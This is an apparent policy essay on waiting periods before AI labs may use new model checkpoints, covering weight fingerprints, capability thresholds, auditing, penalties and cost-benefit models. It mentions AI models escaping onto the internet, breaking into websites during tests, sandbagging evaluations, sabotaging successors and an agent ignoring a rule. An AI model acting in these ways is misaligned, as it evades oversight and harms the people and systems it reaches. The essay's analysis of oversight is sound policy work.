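Most ways of shortening a waiting period depend on a decision that the rule leaves to the developer, such as when training ended, which models count as new, or which research counts as safety work. A more precise rule can remove some of those decisions. annawang (2026) proposed one in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 November. Under this rule, when a developer saves a checkpoint of a new model, it sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing.

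A legislature would first set the wait at 10 days and might later raise it to 90. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only on very long tasks or when many copies work together. Ten days is short even for today's models. miclchen quotes the European Union's code of practice in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, under which at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and actively tested it for three of them.

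### A fingerprint that starts the clock

Anthropic's 14 days begin when training ends, a date that outsiders have to take on trust. A filed fingerprint of the model's weights is firmer evidence, because it shows that those exact weights existed on the day of filing. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can practically construct other weights that match an old one. If a developer files a checkpoint and then trains it for another ten days, the result is a different checkpoint that needs its own filing and wait, so developers can't start the waiting period early by filing an unfinished model.

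annawang expects developers to file checkpoints throughout training. Suppose a training run lasts 60 days and the developer files a checkpoint every day. With a 10-day wait, the checkpoint from day 50 becomes available on day 60, just as training ends. Researchers can always use a version 10 days behind the newest one, so they may hardly notice the wait if the last 10 days of training add little. If the wait began at the end of training and also covered earlier checkpoints, they would get nothing from that run until day 70.

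Using exact fingerprints also discourages safety fixes, because a fix changes the weights and so restarts the wait. annawang mentions starting the clock instead with any checkpoint that is sufficiently similar to the one the company eventually uses. A repaired model would then not need a second wait, but somebody would have to judge the similarity, and the developer would know most about it. For a 10-day wait, requiring an exact match seems better, because a second wait would add little delay. A 90-day wait would need some allowance for repairs.

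The developer may keep training the checkpoint's own weights during the wait. annawang considered blocking this too, but then each checkpoint would hold up the run, so developers would save fewer of them for testing. Better methods would also pile up unused while training was stopped, creating an overhang. These are good reasons to allow training, but a rule that bars only the newest model causes only a small delay. Training itself can also be dangerous. The OpenAI model that got onto the internet on 20 September was in training at the time.

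### Five small updates or one large one

Under annawang's rule, a model family has to wait as soon as any of its checkpoints, from any stage of training, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The rule exempts weak and harmless models by setting a minimum level of capability. If a developer says a model isn't covered and later finds that it is, the developer faces a penalty, which the proposal doesn't specify.

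The threshold is cumulative because each new model is compared with the last model to complete its wait. Suppose that last model scores 100 on an agreed test, and a new model must wait 60 days if it scores at least 10 points more. In 100 days the developer can reach a score of 120, either with one large release or with five updates of 4 points each. A per-model threshold would instead compare each update with the model just before it. The table shows when researchers could start using each model, assuming that whether a model is covered by the law is settled on the day it is finished.

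| Model | Score | Finished | Usable under a per-model threshold | Usable under a cumulative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | 104 | Day 20 | Day 20 | Day 20 |
| Update 2 | 108 | Day 40 | Day 40 | Day 40 |
| Update 3 | 112 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 120 |
| Update 4 | 116 | Day 80 | Day 80 | Day 140 |
| Update 5 | 120 | Day 100 | Day 100 | Day 160 |
| One large release | 120 | Day 100 | Day 160 | Day 160 |

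Splitting the release lets the developer use the 120-point model 60 days sooner if the threshold is per-model. Under a cumulative threshold, the developer can't use that model until day 160 whether or not it splits the release, so splitting gains it only early use of the first two updates.

The cumulative threshold can still let a stronger model skip the wait. On day 120 the 112-point model completes its wait and becomes the new basis for comparison. A model that scores 121 and finishes the next day is only 9 points better, so it could go straight into research while the weaker 120-point model waits until day 160. annawang's use of families mostly prevents this, because every checkpoint in a covered family has to wait. The developer would have to train a separate family to avoid the wait, which is expensive. A simpler fix would be to require a wait for any model at least as capable as one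 still waiting.

These rules require a capability score that people trust. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests to make it harder to game. A developer might train its model to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks and having AI reviewers search the company's work for signs of it. But Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

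Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would base the threshold on danger instead of improvement. They argue that if governments have to slow AI down, they should first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. This threshold would not restrict harmless improvements, but applying it takes far more expertise than comparing two scores.

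### Nine months instead of ten days

The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would apply to every model, so nobody would have to decide whether an update was large enough to trigger a waiting period.

On 1 December 2026, such a rule would have let Anthropic's researchers use the first version of Claude Mythos, which was in internal use by 24 February. It would have barred them from using the three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The model that finished in July would already have been available under a 90-day wait.

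The nine-month rule restricts only AI research, so a company could sell a new model long before its own researchers were allowed to build the next one with it. The AI Futures Project thinks this would help society respond, and problems would have much more time to surface. If a flaw takes an average of 60 days of normal use to surface, it has a 99% chance of surfacing in nine months of normal use, but less than a 2% chance in ten days of testing at a tenth of the normal rate of use. A flaw that takes an average of 600 days would have a 37% chance of surfacing in nine months. The nine-month figures assume that the company releases the model promptly, which Anthropic did not do with Mythos.

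The long lag would also delay the first opportunity for a model capable of sabotaging its successor to do so. The AI Futures Project expects the lag to slow progress most if AI research is about to accelerate sharply, and hopes that people who doubt such an acceleration is coming will therefore accept the rule as a minor burden. A shorter wait would do much less. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

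The group drew up its proposals in about a week and calls them tentative. It doesn't explain in detail why it chose nine months over six or twelve. It also mentions a fixed ceiling on the capability of models used for AI research, but that would bring back the measurement problem. The group thinks a permanent ceiling would be feasible within one country only if it were fairly high.

### Telling safety work from capability research

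annawang allows safety testing and nothing else, while Anthropic allows alignment, security and safety work of any kind. The narrower exemption is easier to police. An auditor needs to ask only whether staff are testing the checkpoint or using it to get work done. Nobody has to decide whether a piece of code will help to build future models, because the checkpoint may not write code for the company at all.

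Some tests produce useful research, however. During an evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model found a faster way to train a language model. A law could require the developer to withhold such results from its researchers until the wait ends, though the staff who ran the test would still know them. The narrow exemption also prevents safety researchers from using the most capable model to help with their work, and fewer people use the model in ways that reveal its flaws.

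The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, since most projects probably mix the two and the company knows more about them than any official. It suggests instead requiring each company to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would then bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

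The group would start with about 5% of a company's computing power, a small enough share that the loss would be tolerable even if all of it went into capability research, and later raise the share to perhaps 25%. Auditors could approve exceptions to the publication requirement, such as for code that would reveal a model's design. A company may also keep its best methods out of experiments it has to publish, which makes those experiments less relevant to its real models.

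A waiting period could use the same test. The new model could help with any research the company agreed to publish, and the auditor would only check that the publication was complete. The risk is that an advance in capability would then reach every rival at once. The AI Futures Project would like its nine-month rule to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

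### What an auditor could verify

A filed fingerprint doesn't show what the company did with the model, so an auditor also needs records of which weights each computing job loaded. OpenAI's embedded assessors may already see checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems where their work requires it, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But one of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An auditor checking a legal waiting period should be free to report unconfirmed statements from employees to the regulator.

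Searching for a forbidden model by its fingerprint is unreliable, because changing a single weight gives the copy a new fingerprint while its behavior stays almost identical. It would be safer for the company's research computers to run only models whose fingerprints have been cleared. OpenAI's Control Room already stops research jobs that lack approval, so a similar check looks feasible. The blogger at Tech Trenches, whose coding agent ignored a rule written in capitals, considers rules binding only when they are enforced by checks built into the code.

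Cryptography may eventually help. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, can prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. An auditor could pick replies at random from the company's research records and demand proof that a cleared model wrote them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that in tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use. At that rate, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the computing required. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the code exactly matches the mathematics behind it.

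Even a perfect proof covers only the replies that the company hands over. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently can't confirm that the system an inspector tested is the one in use, or that the record of the test is complete. Fingerprints address only the first problem.

| Question | What an auditor could establish | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
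| When did the wait begin? | The date on which the developer filed the exact weights | Whether the company had a very similar checkpoint earlier |
| Which model did a job use? | The fingerprint in the job's records | Whether other computers ran jobs without records |
| Does the model have to wait? | Its scores on the auditor's own tests | Whether it deliberately did badly |
| Did staff only test it? | The instructions they gave it and what it produced | What they learned from the tests and used elsewhere |

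In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying what data centres are doing aren't ready to deploy. He is writing about a treaty between countries that expect each other to cheat. Within the United States, the AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors backed by government enforcement should be enough.

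### Penalties

Verification achieves little if developers face little penalty for breaking the rule. The blogger thezvi supports Amodei's calls for risk reports and mandatory testing but sees no effective enforcement behind them so far. He thinks any developer could game a required report, and he says Anthropic has already shown it will write one framework for California's law and a different one "for real". A waiting period is harder to satisfy on paper alone because the required days have to pass.

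annawang hasn't settled the penalty for wrongly claiming that a model is exempt, and a weak one would leave the rule open to the same criticism. Suppose that using a model 60 days early is worth $1 billion to a developer and that auditors catch one violation in four. If the developer keeps the advantage even when auditors catch it, the fine has to exceed $4 billion before cheating stops paying. Better detection reduces the fine that the law needs, and protection for whistleblowers may be the cheapest way to get it. Adding time to the developer's next wait might deter cheating better than a fine, since time is what the developer stands to gain.

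### Waivers, refusals and official power

In annawang's version of the rule, the auditor counts the days but can't refuse anything. The auditor's one discretionary power is to allow early use in an emergency, such as when one model is doing harm and a newly repaired version could help stop it. The permission covers one named checkpoint and one incident, and a standards body or the legislature must confirm or revoke it within a set number of days. This is much narrower than a waiver for companies whose rivals have moved ahead. The review should come soon, because revoking the permission can't undo what the checkpoint has already done.

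A waiver for competition with China would be the hardest to resist. The AI Futures Project says that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. A government could judge Chinese dominance to be imminent at almost any time, because outsiders know little about either side's best models. If the law allows this waiver at all, it should state the evidence required and set an end date.

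The power to lengthen the wait can also be abused. Amodei wants a qualified agency to have the power to extend the 60-to-90-day period. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but never how to control the officials who could shut it down. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the outside auditors would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The article is a polemic, but any rule that relies on auditors needs to keep them independent of the companies they check.

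The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is worried about powers that the American executive already uses. No specific statute defines when the executive may keep a model off the market. The executive doesn't have to meet set criteria or publish its reasons, and the company cannot appeal. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said that the administration would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The Cato Institute fears that a president could use these powers against a company whose model he considers too "woke".

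A fixed wait gives officials little room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that limits on computing power apply equally to all frontier companies and make corruption easier to catch than case-by-case judgements of risk do. Fist and colleagues also want to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. There is little room for favouritism in annawang's rule, except in judging which models are substantially more capable.

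A fixed wait ends on schedule even when something is wrong. Treating an agency's silence as refusal would prevent that, but it would also let a hostile agency block a company by ignoring it, without making a decision the company could challenge. According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei's plan would subject the power to block unsafe models to "a defined administrative process".

A law could reserve default refusal for a few stated situations. The waiting period would be the same for every covered model, and most models could then be used in research without the agency's approval. A model would need that approval if the developer had not handed over its test results or had not explained a serious incident that happened during the wait. The agency would have to decide by a deadline and publish its reasons, and the developer could go to court if the agency refused or missed the deadline. An official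 with little technical knowledge could tell whether the test results had arrived, though she might need help judging whether an explanation was good enough.

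## How large the net benefit is

An approval gate gives an approver the chance to stop a flawed model and gives everyone more time before the next generation arrives. It also delays the benefits of better AI and helps rivals who don't wait. Even if developers can't evade the gate, it is worth having only if the benefits outweigh these harms. Nobody has measured any of these effects, but rough estimates can show which matter most.

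### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have known since the 1970s that it can be better to postpone something that looks worthwhile. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered wild land that somebody wants to develop. If people build on it and later learn that the wilderness was precious, they can't restore it, but if they leave it alone, they can still build later. Leaving the land alone therefore has an extra value, because it lets people act on what they learn. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The OECD calls this extra value quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

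The same reasoning applies to succession. Suppose that letting a new model build its successor brings a gain of 10 if the model is sound and a loss of 150 if it has a serious flaw, and that 5% of models have one. Going ahead at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150, or 2. Waiting 60 days reduces the value by 0.5, but 63% of flaws surface in that time. The expected value of waiting is 6.2 if the approver stops every model with a known flaw, and 1.5 if the approver ignores the evidence. The difference of 4.7 is the quasi-option value.

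Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the option value used in investment theory, which is the net value of waiting. In the example, the net value is 6.2 − 2, or 4.2. A legislator needs the net figure because it accounts for what is lost by waiting.

If the developer could undo the step completely as soon as a flaw appeared, it could go ahead at once, stop if necessary, and end up with 6.7, slightly more than by waiting. Keeping the choice open is therefore most valuable when a step can't be undone. Succession is partly reversible. A developer can delete a successor that is still on its own computers and train another, but it can't make its researchers forget what they learned, or recall a successor that has escaped.

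*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. The paper proves that a cap on how fast the firm may scale up gives society the best guaranteed outcome, even if the regulator knows less than the firm and can't tell what the firm knows. This is close to an argument for a gate even when its reviewers are poorly informed. However, the regulator in the model adjusts the cap as it learns, so the result doesn't support a fixed wait that nobody can extend. The model also has only one firm and assumes that the firm loses too if the technology proves harmful.

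### What new evidence is worth

Let *p* be the chance that a new model has a serious flaw, *q* the chance that the flaw surfaces in time, and *a* the chance that the approver then refuses. If a flawed model does harm *H* when it goes ahead, and a refusal prevents that harm, then:

expected harm avoided = *p* × *q* × *a* × *H*

If *p* is 5%, the chance of detection is 63% and *a* is 50%, the gate avoids about 1.6% of *H*. The expected harm without a gate is 5% of *H*, so the gate removes just under a third of it. If *a* falls to 10%, the gate avoids 0.3% of *H*, or about 6% of the expected harm. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows *p* or *a*, and the 63% comes from the earlier detection model, for a 60-day wait at full use.

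| Share of *H* avoided | Approver refuses half of known flaws | Approver refuses a tenth | Approver never refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days at full use (*q* = 63%) | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 14 days at full use (*q* = 21%) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 60 days at a tenth of full use (*q* = 10%) | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0% |

Making the approver more willing to refuse raises these figures without lengthening the wait. Increasing *a* from 10% to 50% multiplies the benefit by five. Extending the wait from 60 to 90 days raises *q* from 63% to 78%, which increases the benefit by less than a quarter.

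The formula overstates the benefit if the worst flaws are also the hardest to find. Suppose four in five serious flaws are crude, with a 75% chance of being found and a 60% chance that the approver then refuses. The rest are subtle sabotage, with chances of 15% and 10%, and each does 20 times as much harm. The average chances are still 63% and 50%, but the gate removes only about 9% of the expected harm instead of nearly a third.

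Approvers will also refuse some sound models. If they refuse one in ten sound models, they hold back about six of them for every flawed one they stop. This could still be worthwhile if *H* is a catastrophe, because a wrongful refusal only causes delay, but it would not be if *H* is an embarrassing but repairable breach.

### If the approver never refuses

If the approver always says yes, new evidence never changes the decision, so the value of the delay depends only on what people do with the extra time, especially how much safety research they complete.

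Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts a value on that time. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous. But the current model may also cause a catastrophe, and the longer people use it, the more chances it has. If development afterwards follows the same path at the same pace, the value of a short extra wait, per month, is:

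value = *m* × *A* − *w*

Here *A* is the total danger still ahead, *m* is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the danger from the current model during that month.

Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan sets *m* at 8.3% to match the group's estimate that strict oversight would reduce this chance to 40%. These figures are judgements, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

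In this scenario, a three-week delay at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If the risk at full speed were 10% and the other dangers shrank in proportion, the same delay would lower that risk by about half a percentage point. In both cases, the delay removes almost 6% of the danger. Applied to the 5% chance of a serious flaw, this reduction is worth about 0.3% of *H*, roughly the value of new evidence when the approver refuses one time in ten.

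If safety research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and this kind of delay only prolongs exposure to the current model. Gan simulates a rule that makes capability researchers use an older model, as a waiting period does on a small scale. With a lag of 21 months and useless safety research, the simulated chance of catastrophe rises by 16.8 percentage points, because the rule prolongs the last months of development, when the models are most dangerous. Across ten assumptions about safety research, the effect of such a lag ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall.

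A pause that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety work lowers the risk more, by 21 to 68 points across the same ten cases. Anthropic's 14-day rule doesn't require the company to move any computing power.

### How much of the delay lasts

A developer can recover part of a delay afterwards, using the overhang of ideas and computing power. If it recovers a share *c* of the lost progress, then a delay of *d* days has this effective length:

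effective delay = *d* × (1 − *c*)

If Anthropic recovers half the progress lost in its six-week training delay, the effective delay is three weeks. A 14-day bar on using the newest model delays research by 1.6 to 5.3 days on METR's figures, and recovering half of that would leave a delay of 0.8 to 2.7 days.

Gan's model gives one reason to expect developers to make up some of the lost time. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a developer that stops work has more of it when work resumes. A 12-month stop at the start delays the finish by only about five months. By the same equations, a six-week stop delays the finish by about 15 days if it comes at the start and about 30 days if it comes a year later. The later stop causes a longer delay because the developer has less time left to catch up.

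A developer that makes up three weeks of lost progress over the next 12 weeks does 15 weeks' work in that time, a pace 25% above normal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a large overhang could lead to explosive advances after a pause, in a world that has had no chance to get used to weaker systems.

Gan finds that catching up can instead reduce the risk, because people spend less time exposed to each dangerous model. In the scenario, a year-long stop at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. That result assumes that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If fast advances are more dangerous, as Gan accepts they may be, catching up could add to the risk. The overhang from six weeks is probably too small to change the risk much, though it does shorten the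 delay. The overhang from several years could change the risk a great deal.

### What waiting costs

The largest possible harm from a gate is that people die waiting for medicine that better AI would have helped to discover. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, a gate that postponed it by three weeks would lead to about 3.6 million deaths, or about 0.04% of a world population of 8.2 billion. Counting only the lives of people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. The half-point reduction calculated from Gan's model is more than ten times that, if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

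That comparison exaggerates the harm of delay, since superintelligence would not end all deaths on its first day. A gate on capability research also leaves current models on sale. Fist and Khan argue that limits on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could use the same staff and chips to apply AI in other fields. This is plausible for chips, though a company that expects the limits to end soon has less reason to reorganise its research.

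A gate may also cause a careful developer to lose its lead to a less careful one. Suppose a rival has no gate and its models have a 10% chance of a serious flaw, compared with 5% for the careful developer's models. If the approver rejects half of the models with known flaws, the gate still reduces the overall risk as long as it raises the rival's chance of building the next generation first by less than 24 percentage points. If the approver rejects only a tenth, the limit is 6 points. A law that binds both developers largely removes this problem, but it can't bind a foreign rival.

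The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, according to Gan. An effective delay of three weeks uses up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. Six such delays take about four months, which is the whole lead at the low end of the range. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead for extra precautions, because this requires no new regulator and ends by itself once a competitor catches up. But he notes that the lead today is only a few months and that it is unclear who holds it.

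False assurance is the easiest drawback to overlook. If 5% of models have a serious flaw, then 3.5% of approved models still have one when the approver refuses half of the models with known flaws, and 4.7% when it refuses a tenth. Approval is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose the developer's later checks would have caught a fifth of flawed models, but its staff halve those checks because the model has official approval. They would then miss flaws in another 0.5% of all models, more than the 0.3% that the weaker approver stops.

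Bostrom adds that paperwork may crowd out real work on reducing risk, and that a pause that comes too early may persuade people that pauses are pointless. A gate that delays dozens of harmless models before it stops a dangerous one runs the second risk every few weeks.

### Jones and Bostrom on timing

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly people's enjoyment of extra wealth declines as they get richer. The planner accepts much more risk if AI also saves lives.

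To illustrate the first result with invented numbers, suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 8% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. The planner should stop once life is worth eight times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing it then cancels out the 8% gain. Suppose life is worth five times a year's consumption at the start. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner continues for 38 years and accepts a 31% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner stops after five years, having accepted a 5% chance of extinction.

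This is a decision about when to stop for good, so it has little bearing on a wait of 14 or 60 days. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the analysis to pauses. He later found that an error in his code had produced solutions that were only locally optimal. With the corrected code, some pause is optimal in certain cases.

Other models compare the risk from AI with the other risks humanity faces in the meantime. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is more dangerous than the other threats it could help prevent, and to increase it otherwise. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work would remove more risk than other threats pose during that year. If safety work cuts AI risk by a fifth each year,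 humanity should wait until AI risk falls to about 0.5% if other threats carry a 0.1% annual risk, or to about 5% if they carry a 1% annual risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to accept.

Bostrom considers only what would be best for people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would raise their average life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97%.

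He then allows the launch to wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let *R*₀ be the initial risk of extinction, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the annual death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best time to wait is:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*R*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, he recommends launching at once. The table gives the waits that follow from the formula.

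| Initial risk | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

At a 20% initial risk, the longest wait is in the middle column, where safety progress is moderate. The wait is shorter when progress is slow, because delay reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. It is also shorter when progress is fast, because the safety work is finished sooner.

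Bostrom's death rate makes these waits too short. A constant rate of 1 in 40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Most deaths come late in life, so few people die during a short delay even though remaining life expectancy is about 40 years. With a death rate of 0.75%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, since the world's population is ageing, but Bostrom's claim that the best delays are usually modest depends a good deal on the constant 2.5% rate.

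Counting future generations could change the answer even more. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, if future people count, very long delays can be best when they lower the risk of extinction. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But even on Bostrom's assumptions, which favour speed, the best wait in several cells of the table is far longer than 90 days.

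### Short and late, or long and early

Bostrom prefers a short pause late in development to a long one early on. Before superintelligence exists, safety researchers must work on weaker substitutes. Once they have the finished system, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He therefore expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, it is best to finish the system sooner and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

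Bostrom also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which a fixed delay doesn't allow. He stresses that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing (as measured by *a*) and able to act on the results.

Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about timing in the main scenario. An extra month of pause is most valuable at the start, and after month 16 of 18 it does more harm than good. This is because knowledge gained early makes every later model safer, while a late pause leaves people living with a very dangerous one. Gan finds a later pause better if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what people learn early on becomes obsolete. The best 12-month pause then starts in month nine and lowers the chance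 of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start, so choosing the wrong date matters far less than not pausing at all.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a finished model is dangerous before its launch. In Bostrom's basic model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when people launch it, so studying it in the laboratory for another month adds no risk of that kind. In Gan's model, a capable AI is dangerous for as long as people operate it. OpenAI's accidents support Gan on this point, since its models broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare site during tests. But earlier models had given no reason to expect the persistence of OpenAI's long-running model, which supports Bostrom's view that researchers learn most from the system itself.

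A gate between generations applies again to each new model, so it doesn't require a choice between early and late. Legislators could start with a short wait and lengthen it as models become more capable. Safety staff could study each finished model, as Bostrom wants, and what they learned would protect all the later ones, as Gan wants. Confining the model during the wait would limit the danger that worries Gan, though fewer flaws surface under strict confinement.

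### When a gate is worth having

The value of a gate depends on the circumstances much more than on the exact number of days.

| Situation | Net benefit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| All leading developers wait, safety staff test the model heavily, and the approver is willing to refuse | Much | Evidence surfaces and stops flawed models, and nobody loses a lead |
| The approver never refuses, but developers stop capability research and move its computing power to safety | Much if safety research is productive, little if not | The benefit comes from work done in the extra time |
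| Developers bar only the newest model for 14 days and nobody can extend the wait | Little | Researchers lose a few days at most and soon recover some of them |
| Developers keep the new model in storage and carry on with the old one | Little | No flaws surface, and research continues |
| Developers could easily undo the step, or a flawed model would do only minor harm | Little, or slightly less than nothing | Keeping the choice open is worth less than the delay costs |
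| One careful developer waits while a reckless rival is close behind | Less than nothing if the rival takes the lead | A more dangerous model arrives first |
| Staff relax their own checks because a model has approval | Less than nothing if the approver seldom refuses | They miss more flaws than the gate stops |
| A very dangerous model stays in wide use during the wait and safety research achieves little | Less than nothing | People are exposed to the model for longer and gain no protection |
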